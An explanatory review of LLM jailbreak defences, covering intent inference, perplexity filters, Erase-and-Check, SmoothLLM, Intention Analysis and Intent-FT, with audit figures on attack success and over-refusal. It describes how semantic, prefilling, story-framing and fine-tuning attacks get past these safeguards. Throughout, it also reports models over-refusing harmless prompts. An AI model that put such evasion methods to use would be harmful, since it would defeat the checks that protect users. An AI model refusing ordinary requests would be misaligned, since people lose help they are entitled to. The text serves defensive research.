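# Whether attackers can adapt to AI safeguards that infer intent, and what other layers are needed

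## Semantic attacks, intent inference and the attacker who learns the defence

Intent inference is a safeguard for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It estimates the user's purpose and uses that estimate to decide how the system responds. Researchers took it up because filters built to spot suspicious wording tend to miss harmful requests made in ordinary, polite language. Attackers can also read about intent inference and change how they ask.

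### Refusals and jailbreaks

Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and some of what they learn could help a person hurt others. Developers therefore train them further to refuse certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally did this. The model learned either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the intent behind the request as it seemed to the model.

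The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user of the system. Planting instructions in a web page for a model to find later is a different kind of attack and needs other defences.

Some jailbreaks depend on strings of characters that a program has optimised against a model. These strings usually look like noise to a human reader. Perplexity, the usual measure of this oddness, is high when a reference model assigns a text low probability. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed filtering on perplexity, found that nearly 90% of the strings from one well-known optimisation method scored above 1,000, far outside the range of normal prose. The string also tends to sit in one place, typically at the end of the request,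 so a defence can delete or scramble it and leave a plain harmful request that the model already refuses.

Semantic attacks have neither weakness. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six published defences, calls a jailbreak semantic if its text is fluent, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary writing, and if removing any one short part would not neutralise the attack, because the harm lies in the meaning of the whole text.

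A blunt harmful request also meets both conditions if they are read literally, because it is fluent and has nothing to cut out. In a semantic attack, however, the attacker chooses language that leads the model, or a filter near it, not to treat the request as harmful. The request must keep its harmful meaning without the wording that would signal it. This makes it harder for surface-form defences to catch, since they react to wording or text statistics, and none of those in the audit gave consistent protection. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences against semantic attacks need to work at the level of intent.

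### Topic, purpose and consequences

Latent intent is a purpose that a request's wording does not state. Distinguishing between the request's topic, the requester's purpose, and the consequences of answering makes it easier to see what a safeguard must do to infer that intent.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives an example in the guidance it published for its models in January 2026: "How do I whittle a knife?" A parent preparing for a camping trip could ask this, and so could someone who means to hurt a relative. Both would be asking about woodcarving. Answering has little consequence either way, because carving instructions are easy to find and most kitchens already contain a better knife. According to the guidance, Claude should answer the plain question but refuse if the user adds that the knife is for killing their sister. The addition reveals the user's purpose without changing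 the topic, and it barely changes the information requested.

Mistaking topic for purpose produces needless refusals. The same guidance lists judging a request harmful on "superficial features" among the faults Claude should avoid. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this mistake with 115 sets of matched prompts that keep the task fixed and vary only the intent. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. The researchers tested twenty models and counted a set as safe only if the model answered all three main versions safely. Models with similar average safety scored differently on this stricter count, and small changes of wording in the ambiguous version could turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

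A defender can learn only so much from this benchmark, because the intent behind its malicious prompts is expressed in their framing, where a model can in principle detect it. Someone hiding that intent would send the ambiguous or benign version.

The apparent purpose of a request can also be a poor guide to how dangerous the answer would be. Yuan and colleagues show two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, that sought the same hazardous technical details. The model fully answered the one that read like a neutral engineering question and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspect, although the information would have been equally dangerous in either reply. The researchers therefore trained models on the safety of the answer, a method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward for a reply is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a clearly unsafe reply earns nothing however useful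 it is. OpenAI compared two models that were meant to differ only in this training, and the new method made replies to ambiguous requests safer while leaving safety on openly malicious ones about the same. OpenAI was testing its own method, though it used prompts sampled from real ChatGPT traffic. Under the revised policy, the model should still disengage when a user announces a wish to do harm.

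Anthropic reaches a related position through a thought experiment in which 1,000 different people send the same message. The model cannot tell them apart, so its reply works as a policy towards all of them. Some help is so dangerous that the model should withhold it even if only one sender in a million would misuse it. The model can give other help even when most senders mean ill, because they could do so little harm with it. Neither case requires the model to infer intent. Inference is useful between these extremes, when the answer would help many people, a few could use it to cause harm, and the text gives some clue about who those few are.

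### The bet behind intent inference

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that now covers 272 studies, lists "intention detection" as a class of defence and "intent concealment" as a class of attack. Some defences have the model extract the essential intention of a request before answering, an approach that *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) traces to a method called Intention Analysis. Others use a separate component. In *SRD-GUARD* (Wang and Wan, 2026), for instance, a model rewrites each request five times to remove the story around it, and the system then scores the risk of what remains.

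Inferring intent may work even against an attacker who tries to hide it. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents another defence of this kind, points out that a successful jailbreak has to get past the defence while keeping enough of its harmful intent to draw an unsafe answer from the model behind it. If the attacker disguises the request too heavily, the model answers the disguised version instead. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments, where a low success rate sometimes meant only that the model had failed to carry out the transformed request. So if the answering model can recover the real request, a safeguard of similar ability might recover it too.

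This seems right for requests that wrap a recognisable harmful goal in a story, but it is less convincing for requests that leave the goal out. A model has to understand a task to help an attacker with it, but it can complete the task without working out what the result is for. The would-be attacker with the whittling question would get an equally useful answer without mentioning the sister.

### Four measures

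Suppose a chatbot has a detector in front of it, and the system refuses whatever the detector flags. The counts below are invented.

| Outcome | 100 attacks | 900 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the request, system refuses | 80 | 45 |
| Detector passes it, model refuses anyway | 8 | 9 |
| Detector passes it, model answers | 12 | 846 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful content. If all twelve answers in the bottom row contain that content, the attack success rate is 12%. This is lower than the miss rate because the model itself stopped eight of the attacks that the detector missed.

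The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags, which here is 45 of 900, or 5%. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. If resemblance explains every refusal in the right-hand column, 54 of the 900 harmless requests were over-refused, or 6%. A safeguard can always improve its recall by flagging more requests, or even all of them, so a recall figure is nearly meaningless without a false-positive rate. Wang and Wan argue that existing defences either miss disguised attacks or refuse too many legitimate requests.

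The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how common attacks are. In the table, one request in ten is an attack. If it were one in a thousand, the same detector would flag about 5,000 harmless requests for every 80 attacks it caught, so about 98% of flags would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

Measuring the attack success rate also requires a judge, either a person or, more often, another model, to decide whether an answer contains the harmful content. Pratap and colleagues used a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 and had three people check a subset of its labels. Hong and colleagues re-judged identical outputs, changing only the description of the harmful behaviour given to the judge, and got different success rates. They treat every such figure as specific to the model, attack, defence, sample of prompts and judge that produced it. Success rates of 12% and 4%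 in two papers may therefore be consistent with each other.

### Static tests and adaptive attackers

These numbers all describe one set of attacks. A static test evaluates a defence on a fixed set of attacks written without regard to that defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, changes approach in response to it and can try repeatedly. Pratap and colleagues say that their audit is a static test. They used prompts already in public circulation and assumed an attacker who does not know which defence is in place. This was a reasonable choice for their purpose, since a defence that fails against attacks already in circulation will hardly do better against attacks designed for it. But a defence that passes a static test may be strong, or it may have passed because nobody in the test was trying to beat it. Pratap and colleagues also did not, in general, measure over-refusal.

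Defenders should care about an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts, not just one. With the 12% success rate in the table, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Real attempts are not independent. Ten versions of one idea may all fail together, which helps the defender, while an attacker who learns from each refusal has a higher chance of success than this calculation gives.

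NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find. It also observes that new defences often look very powerful but prove weak against attacks their designers did not foresee, and it asks researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), for example, includes such a test and reports that its intent-extraction defence, SENTINEL, withstands adaptive attacks on the extraction step. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried and what they knew about the defence.

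An adaptive attacker does not need to see inside the model. Researchers call it white-box access when an attacker can inspect a model's parameters, and black-box access when the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. An attacker with only black-box access may still have read the paper that describes the safeguard.

In this situation, cryptographers follow the rule that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the rule in the nineteenth century, and the American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". The rule is practical because designs leak and are slow to replace, while the owner of a cipher can change a key quickly.

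Intent inference fits the rule badly, because it is hard to say what its key would be. An operator can keep the exact instructions, the detector's parameters and the refusal threshold private, but an attacker learns a little about them from every answer and refusal, and the general method is usually published. Secrecy may still slow an attacker down. Even so, anyone deciding whether to rely on the safeguard should assume that attackers know its design, and ask whether it holds against an attacker who understands it and can keep trying. If it holds only in part, they should also ask which other controls would catch the requests it misses.

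## Finding the assumption a defence depends on

Every jailbreak defence relies on some property of the attacks it is meant to stop. A filter for strange-looking text, for instance, works only if attacks look strange. Anyone assessing a defence can first write that property down as a condition that an attack either meets or fails to meet, then work out what results to expect if attacks fail to meet it, and then run the tests. The order matters because a prediction made before testing can turn out wrong, whereas people can explain almost any result after seeing it.

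Pratap and colleagues organised their audit this way and fixed their predictions before looking at the data. They assembled 100 single-turn attack prompts, some their own and the rest from more than 40 public sources such as forums, code repositories and academic papers. They sent these to six open-weight models, which anyone can run because their parameters are public. The models had between 14 and 35 billion parameters and ran on a local workstation, with no company moderation system between attacker and model. The test was static, and the attacker could only send requests and read the answers.

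The audit produced 13,800 records from a smaller number of attacks, because the researchers scored the same prompts repeatedly under different settings. Of these records, 6,000 are for a conversation monitor, which missed most of the successful multi-turn attacks. The rest cover five single-turn defences. Two are filters, which either block a request or pass it on unchanged. The other three alter the request several times and take a vote on the results.

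### Filters for strange or detachable text

Perplexity filtering makes the simplest assumption, that attack prompts contain text a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ), where pₜ is the probability a reference model gives token t given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, combined this score with the prompt's length in a small classifier, because a plain threshold flagged too many harmless prompts. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a version that scores the prompt in short windows, so that a long ordinary passage cannot offset the high perplexity of a short strange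 one.

All these versions assume that attacks are improbable text. Semantic attacks are fluent by definition, so Pratap and colleagues predicted that these attacks' perplexity would overlap with that of harmless prompts or fall below it, and that the filter would miss them at every threshold. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Because it scores a prompt before any model answers, those records test it on only the same 100 prompts at five thresholds. But the result agrees with Google's experience of a related problem, malicious instructions hidden in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against attacks made of unreadable tokens but poorly against readable ones.

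*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erase-and-Check, a defence that assumes the attack is a harmful request with something added to it. In its basic form, the defence deletes tokens one at a time from the end of the prompt, up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the defence labels the prompt harmful.

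This guarantees a minimum detection rate. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request and the defence deletes up to 20, one of the shortened versions must be the original request. The defence therefore does at least as well as its filter does on harmful requests with nothing added. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed rate was 92% on a standard set of harmful requests. The guarantee doesn't cover a request whose harm runs through the whole text, because no deletion leaves a plain harmful request behind.

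If the defence fails this way, deleting more of the prompt should not help, and the shortened versions of a prompt should all receive the same verdict. Pratap and colleagues found both. Attack success was 13.16% whether they deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the versions of a prompt all received the same verdict in each of the 1,800 records.

In 283 records, every version counted as unsafe. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, the defence should have flagged all of them, but Pratap and colleagues list 91 as jailbreaks that it missed. Their implementation may have used the label differently. The success rate was also identical at three depths, which suggests that the three settings shared one set of answers. If so, the flat line is weaker evidence than three separate runs would have been. The argument still holds, because a defence that works by removing an attachment cannot help when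 there is none.

### Altering the request and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed in *SmoothLLM* that machine-optimised attack strings are fragile, and that randomly changing a tenth of their characters could bring their success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of a request, randomly changes characters in each, and judges whether the model's answer to each copy is a jailbreak. It then returns one of the answers from the majority side.

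SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack ends in a string that stops working once at least k of its characters change. If α is the probability that one altered copy of the prompt fails to jailbreak the model, then with N copies the probability that the defence succeeds is the sum, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, of C(N,t) αᵗ (1−α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ. For ten copies, this is 99.4% if α is 0.8 but only 3.3% if α is 0.2, so the vote is reliable only if the alterations usually break the attack. A fictional scenario keeps its meaning when some letters are swapped, so for a successful semantic attack α should be close to zero, and the system should behave roughly as if it had no defence. When Pratap and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and a tenth of the characters swapped, mean attack success was 15.17%, against 13.33% with no defence.

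*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that hides words instead of changing letters. It masks random words in copies of the prompt, asks the model to fill the gaps with fluent text, and takes a vote over the answers to the restored copies. The paper's mathematical guarantee covers word replacement in classification tasks such as sorting news stories; for jailbreaks it offers only experiments. The defence helps if filling the gaps removes the attack and keeps the rest of the prompt. With a semantic attack, filling the gaps restores the attack, because the most fluent way to complete a fictional scenario with 30% of its words missing is to write the scenario again. Mean attack success under this defence was 10.66%, the lowest of the five, but of the two models that had any successful jailbreaks,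 attack success rose on one and fell on the other.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes Semantic Smoothing, in which the model rewrites the whole request. For each input, a small trained network chooses among seven kinds of rewriting, from correcting the spelling to translating or summarising. The vote follows as before. The defence depends on the assumption that a rewrite can keep the meaning of a request and still break the attack, but those two aims conflict when the harm lies in what the request means. Mean attack success rose to 16.00%.

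The original papers contain contrary evidence. PAIR is an automated attack that produces readable prompts. Robey and colleagues call it a semantic attack, and found that SmoothLLM halved its success on GPT-4 and on Vicuna, an older open model. In the Semantic Smoothing experiments, PAIR's success on Vicuna fell from 100% to 20% with prompts prepared in advance, and from 76% to 34% when the attack ran directly against the defended model. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with the token-level attacks, which fits their conclusion but does not explain these results.

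A better explanation is that some rewrites discard the framing. Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can drop the fictional context that misled the model and leave the bare request. This is consistent with their results on Vicuna, where PAIR succeeded 52% of the time when the only rewrite was spelling correction, 40% with paraphrase and 28% with summary. On ordinary prompts, however, summaries cut the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer from 86.9% to 63.1%. The audit may have tested a weaker version of this defence, since Pratap and colleagues specify seven rewritten copies per prompt but don't say whether they trained the network that chooses the rewrites. In Ji and colleagues' test, PAIR succeeded 44% of the time when rewrites were chosen at random, compared with 20% when the trained network chose them.

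### What the audit's numbers can support

The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that Pratap and colleagues measured. It separates Phi-4 (Microsoft) and Granite 4.1 (IBM) from the four models that refused all 100 prompts even without a defence.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 0 | 13.33 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 4 | 15.17 |
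| Erase-and-Check | 20 | 43 | 11 | 13.16 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36 | 28 | 0 | 10.66 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 1.5 | 16.00 |
| Perplexity filtering | 11 | 52 | 5 | 11.53 |

Four of the six models had no successful attacks even without the defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show a benefit, and averaging over all six makes it look a third of the average benefit for those two. The four zeros are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because developers can train their models on publicly circulating attacks, and zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4%.

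Pratap and colleagues report that defences sometimes make models less safe, because in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than against the same model undefended. Two of the 11 used the perplexity filter, which never fired and so could not have made a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The simplest explanation for those two increases is variation between runs, since the undefended figures rest on one answer per prompt and a language model can answer the same prompt differently a second time.

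The same objection applies to the three increases under Erase-and-Check. Kumar and colleagues designed that defence only to label prompts, yet DeepSeek-r1's rate rose from 0% to 11%, which is very unlikely to be chance according to the audit's statistical test (p below 0.001). Either the audit's version did more than label prompts, or the defended and undefended runs differed in some way besides the defence. That leaves six increases that the defences could have caused.

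The largest of the six is Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM (p about 0.03). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Pratap and colleagues say they did not adjust for the number of comparisons. There were ten, counting only the two models whose rates had room to rise or fall. If no defence had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be roughly a one in four chance of at least one result this extreme.

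The rise may still be real. Phi-4 got worse under all three defences that alter the request and vote, although all three comparisons share one undefended figure, which may have been low by chance. Pratap and colleagues suggest that garbled text weakens a refusal habit the model learned on clean text. Voting could contribute too. If a model complies with 70% of the altered copies of a prompt, it will comply with a majority of ten copies about 85% of the time. If it complies with 30%, that figure drops to about 5%. Voting therefore amplifies whatever the model does more often on a borderline prompt, which can raise or lower the overall rate. The rise could also be a scoring error, since Robey and colleagues warn that some judges mistake a model's confused reply to a garbled prompt for a jailbreak.

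Among the three defences that alter the request and vote, only one change, an improvement, would remain statistically significant after any reasonable correction for the number of comparisons. Granite's rate under Self-Denoised Smoothing fell from 56% to 28% (p below 0.001), though 7% of the runs for that defence ended in errors. Pratap and colleagues treat this drop as noise that happened to help a weak model. The drop fits poorly with their prediction that restoration would rebuild the attack.

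So the audit has stronger evidence for its main conclusion, that none of these defences protects consistently against fluent attacks, than for its claim that they backfire. The evidence is clearest for perplexity filtering, where a specific prediction proved exactly right. For the voting defences, the prediction was close to "no improvement", which a small test can easily appear to confirm. The results support the advice to choose a well-aligned model before choosing a wrapper for single-turn attacks, since every defended version of Phi-4 and Granite did worse than the other four models with no defence.

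### Why the audit recommends working on intent

Each of the five defences looks for a trace that some attacks leave in the text, such as improbable wording, a removable part, or an effect that disappears when the text changes a little. A semantic attack need not leave any of these traces, but it must still convey a request to the model, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences should focus on that request. They suggest detectors that reason about the goal of a prompt or conversation, rewriting that neutralises a harmful goal instead of rewording it, and a well-aligned model paired with light monitoring of whole conversations. The Vicuna results give the second idea some support, since the rewrite that helped most was a summary, which could drop the story and keep the request.

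The audit did not test the kind of intent-inference defence it recommends. It deliberately left out changes to the model's instructions, safety training and output classifiers because it was examining input wrappers. The closest thing it tested was the conversation monitor, which estimated harmful intent and performed badly. The recommendation is therefore an argument by elimination. It explains why safeguards should look for intent, but a safeguard that does so assumes that the text contains enough evidence of the user's purpose and that the component reading the text will interpret it correctly.

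### Four questions for an intent-inference safeguard

Pratap and colleagues end with a four-step check for operators to run before they trust a wrapper. The check also applies to intent inference if operators rephrase each step as a question. It does not cover attackers who adapt, so operators need a separate test for those.

1. What must be true of a request for the safeguard to work? The text has to contain evidence of the purpose, the component has to read it correctly, and the resulting estimate has to change the response. The logs should reveal which condition failed. If successful attacks carry harmless-sounding estimates, either the evidence was missing or the component misread it. If the estimate names a harmful purpose and the model answered in full anyway, the inference worked and the response rule did not.

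2. What is the best result the design could deliver? For voting defences, the audit calculates how much a unanimous vote can prove. With N copies in agreement, the lower confidence limit on the true majority share is 0.025 to the power 1/N, which is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six. Five copies therefore cannot certify even a bare majority. A safeguard that makes a single estimate has no vote to certify, so the useful calculation is how many harmless users it would flag for every attack it caught, at the rate of attacks in the operator's own traffic.

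3. Does the safeguard make anything worse? An average can hide a model that became easier to attack, so the operator should compare attack success model by model and count refusals of harmless requests as well. Repeating the undefended test several times shows how far the figures move when nothing has changed. At least one of the models should fail often without the safeguard, or the test has no room to show a benefit.

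4. Does it still work when the goal is spread over several messages? In the audit, single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results for any of the six models. The four that had refused every single-turn prompt gave way in between 5.0% and 75.7% of multi-turn conversations, even with the monitor running.

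## Making the model state the user's intent before it answers

The simplest way to build intent inference is to have the answering model do it. The model first writes a short statement of what the user seems to want, then writes its reply with that statement in context. Developers can prompt or train the model to do this. Both methods assume that the model can infer a disguised purpose from the request and will base its reply on what it inferred.

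### Intention Analysis

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that needs no training. It sends the model two prompts. The first contains the user's request and asks the model to identify its essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. It also tells the model to begin its reply with a fixed phrase and not to answer the request yet. The second asks for the answer and reminds the model to follow its own safety rules. At that point the whole exchange is still in the model's context, including the original request with any disguise intact.

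The idea is that hiding a harmful question in a story leads the model to focus on the story instead of the question. Most models already refuse the question when it is asked plainly, so having the model restate it plainly before answering may be enough to make it refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, from the six-billion-parameter ChatGLM-6B to DeepSeek-67B-Chat and GPT-3.5. The main attacks were three collections of readable prompts that hide a harmful request in a scenario, and two automated methods that optimise a prompt against a model. When the models stated the user's intent first, the average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.79% on the five models that were easiest to attack, and from 13.8% to 0.1% on the other three. Vicuna-7B took 17.3 seconds to reply instead of 10.2. With SmoothLLM, a defence that queries the model about ten times, it took 102.7 seconds.

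A variant that uses less compute puts both steps into one prompt. On one of the readable collections, it cut the attack success rate on Vicuna-13B from 65.4% to 1.13%, as good as the two-stage version. On ChatGLM-6B, it only reduced the rate from 45.8% to 39.0%, while the two-stage version reduced it to 6.12%, so weaker models seem to need the separate step.

Most of these figures come from a crude scoring method. On all but one of the main datasets, an attack counted as a failure if the reply contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "unethical" as single words. Since the first prompt includes an instruction to consider ethics and legality, a defended model is more likely to use those words even when it goes on to help. The exception is DAN, a set of 1,560 prompts based on jailbreaks that people had shared online. GPT-3.5 graded those replies and agreed with human annotators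 about 96% of the time. The attack success rate on Vicuna-7B still fell from 48.4% to 3.42%, so keyword matching cannot explain the main effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method does not significantly compromise helpfulness, which is fair for MMLU but harder to accept for AlpacaEval. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, Llama3-8B's win rate dropped from 78.8% to 69.6%, and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%.

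It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from inferring intent. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the stated intentions with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens before the model wrote its final answer. Even when they replaced every one, attack success on DAN stayed below 10%. They credit the format of the exchange, which puts an analysis step between the attack and the answer. A defence that only surrounds the request with reminders to be responsible was much less effective, leaving attack success on Vicuna-7B at 41.3%. Correct intentions did help, as attack success fell further when more of them were correct. But a low success rate under this method doesn't show that the model understood what the user wanted.

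### Training the model to uncover the disguise

Earlier researchers found that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of a reply. A model that has learned to open with an apology may have learned little about why it should refuse, and it is vulnerable when something prevents that opening. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) addresses this weakness with a method called Intent-FT, which fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small set of examples) to open by stating the user's intent.

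The harmful part of the training set is 100 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection that pairs plain harmful requests with disguised versions. A teacher model sees both versions, so it can use the plain request to identify the intent behind the disguised one. It writes out the reasoning that leads from the disguised request to the plain one, then a safe reply. The model in training sees only the disguised request and learns to produce the reasoning and the reply. According to the paper's main text, the teacher is DeepSeek-V3, but according to an appendix, GPT-4.1 wrote the intent statements.

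The training set has five harmless examples for each harmful one. For GPT-4.1-mini it has ten, because OpenAI automatically screens fine-tuning data. The harmless examples also include intent statements, although they have no disguise to remove. If only attacks had statements, the model would have to decide that a request was suspicious before analysing it, and attackers disguise requests to prevent that. Yeo and colleagues also kept labels such as "safe" or "harmful" out of the statements, because they feared that a wrong label on a harmless request would make the model refuse it.

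A pair of tags marks the start and end of each statement of intent. The system adds the opening tag to the end of every request, so the model always begins by stating the intent. This especially helps against prefilling, in which the attacker chooses the model's opening words. Prefilling succeeded 41% of the time on undefended Llama and 56% on undefended Qwen, but 3% on both after Intent-FT.

Stating the user's intent gives little protection by itself. Llama still gave harmful answers at a high rate when trained on the 500 harmless examples alone. Adding harmful examples steadily lowered that rate, and about 60 were enough for a robust defence. The model apparently needs training in identifying the plain request behind a disguised one.

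### What the two methods stopped

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini. All three models refused every request in its plain form. Three of the attacks ran on all three models. PAIR violates the assumption that a harmful request will look harmful, and DeepInception violates the assumption that it will stay recognisable inside a story. Adaptive Attack, which is the name of one method and not a term for adaptive attackers in general, violates the assumption that the model is free to refuse in its usual words.

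GPT-4.1 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded, with the mean harm score in brackets.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | PAIR | 88 (9.4) | 32 (7.0) | 19 (3.8) |
| Llama | Adaptive Attack | 90 (9.6) | 17 (3.4) | 7 (1.7) |
| Llama | DeepInception | 49 (7.4) | 0 (1.1) | 0 (1.1) |
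| Qwen | PAIR | 99 (9.9) | 89 (9.7) | 22 (4.0) |
| Qwen | Adaptive Attack | 99 (10.0) | 92 (9.9) | 49 (7.5) |
| Qwen | DeepInception | 63 (8.3) | 0 (1.2) | 6 (2.1) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98 (9.9) | 60 (8.0) | 40 (6.5) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive Attack | 63 (7.1) | 48 (5.4) | 0 (1.0) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DeepInception | 86 (9.1) | 0 (1.0) | 0 (1.5) |

Intention Analysis did far worse here than in its original test, and its results varied widely. With this defense in place, the Adaptive Attack succeeded 17% of the time on Llama but 92% on Qwen, although the two models were almost equally easy to attack undefended. Intent-FT did better in most rows. Its worst result was a 49% attack success rate, also for the Adaptive Attack on Qwen, so the paper's claim that no attack succeeded more than half the time narrowly holds.

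These rates are per harmful request, and the attacker had many tries at each one. PAIR could make up to 45 attempts, and a single success was enough. A 19% success rate per request therefore shows a much stronger defense than 19% per attempt would. PAIR revises its prompt based on the model's replies, but Yeo and colleagues report no attack designed specifically to corrupt the intent statement.

The scoring makes every defence look better than it was, because only a score of 10 counted as a successful attack and even a 9 counted as a failure. If each request contributed one score to the mean, the average score of the failed attacks can be calculated, and it shows how much partial compliance the success rates leave out. On Llama, PAIR's 68 failures against Intention Analysis averaged about 5.6, while its 81 failures against Intent-FT averaged about 2.3. The gap between the two defences is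 therefore wider than PAIR's success rates of 32% and 19% suggest. On GPT-4.1-mini, PAIR's 60 failures against Intent-FT still averaged about 4.2. For an operator worried about partly useful answers to dangerous questions, the mean scores are a better guide than the success rates.

The comparison does not quite isolate the value of stating intent. After the paper's ordinary safety training, which used plain harmful requests with safe replies, PAIR still succeeded at least 96% of the time on all three models. But those examples lacked both the disguises and the intent statements, so either could account for the difference. In a closer test, the researchers taught a Llama model with no chat training to follow instructions, once with intent statements and once without. The version with statements resisted PAIR much better and did about as well on reasoning tests. However, the researchers describe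 the other version only as similar to their ordinary safety training, so it may also have lacked the disguised requests.

### Harmless users and general ability

Yeo and colleagues measured over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that use alarming words innocently, such as one from a student who hopes to "smash" an exam. Intent-FT was the only defence that made both Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refuse fewer of these prompts than they did undefended. Intention Analysis made refusals more common, which the researchers attribute to its repeated safety reminders. In their example, it mistook the exam prompt for a request to cheat.

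XSTest detects defences that react to individual words, so a model that interprets "smash" in context should do well on it. Requests from novelists and security trainers pose a different problem, because they can look very like disguised attacks even though their stated fictional or professional purpose is true. Intent-FT's harmless examples come from a collection of reasoning prompts, while its harmful ones contain a lot of role-play and invented scenarios. If few of the harmless examples use such framing, the model could learn to treat it as a sign of bad intent, and XSTest's short, direct questions would not reveal this.

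General ability changed little in two of the models. The table shows the change in percentage points on ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model | Method | ARC | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Intention Analysis | −4.1 | −6.0 | −3.1 |
| Llama | Intent-FT | −4.8 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen | Intention Analysis | −0.6 | −3.8 | 0.0 |
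| Qwen | Intent-FT | 0.0 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Intention Analysis | +1.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Intent-FT | +0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

The only large drawback of Intent-FT here is that Llama lost nearly five points on ARC. The researchers also tried attaching a special instruction only to the harmful training examples. This gave a stronger defence but severely damaged general performance, so they attached the instruction to every example.

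### When the attacker can change the model

If a company lets customers fine-tune its model, an attacker could train it on harmful examples. In the paper's test, 100 such examples raised attack success to 71% on Llama and 70% on Qwen, while models that had first gone through Intent-FT stayed at 0%. The training data in both cases also included ten safety examples, which contained intent statements for the Intent-FT models. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can require that mixture, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave the safety examples out.

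Yeo and colleagues say the defence does not hold against attackers who have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These attackers can suppress refusals by intervening in the model's internal workings. Intent-FT made a mild intervention of this kind less effective, but a stronger one still produced harmful answers in a significant proportion of cases.

The stronger intervention did make the model less useful to the attacker. On WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, the Intent-FT version of Llama fell from 70.3% to 60.7% in biology after the researchers disabled its refusals. The ordinary version needed only a milder intervention, and its score rose from 70.7% to 74.3%. Because the interventions differed, the stronger one, rather than Intent-FT, may have caused part of the drop. Either way, the drop does not make the weights safe to release,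 because the model still answers about 60% of the biology questions correctly.

### Misreading the intent, or reading it and answering anyway

An attack success rate counts two failures alike: the model may misread the request, or it may read the request correctly and answer anyway.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of models that take images as well as text, uses a judge to decide separately whether a reply shows any recognition of the harm and whether it withholds the help.

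| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reply shows recognition | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
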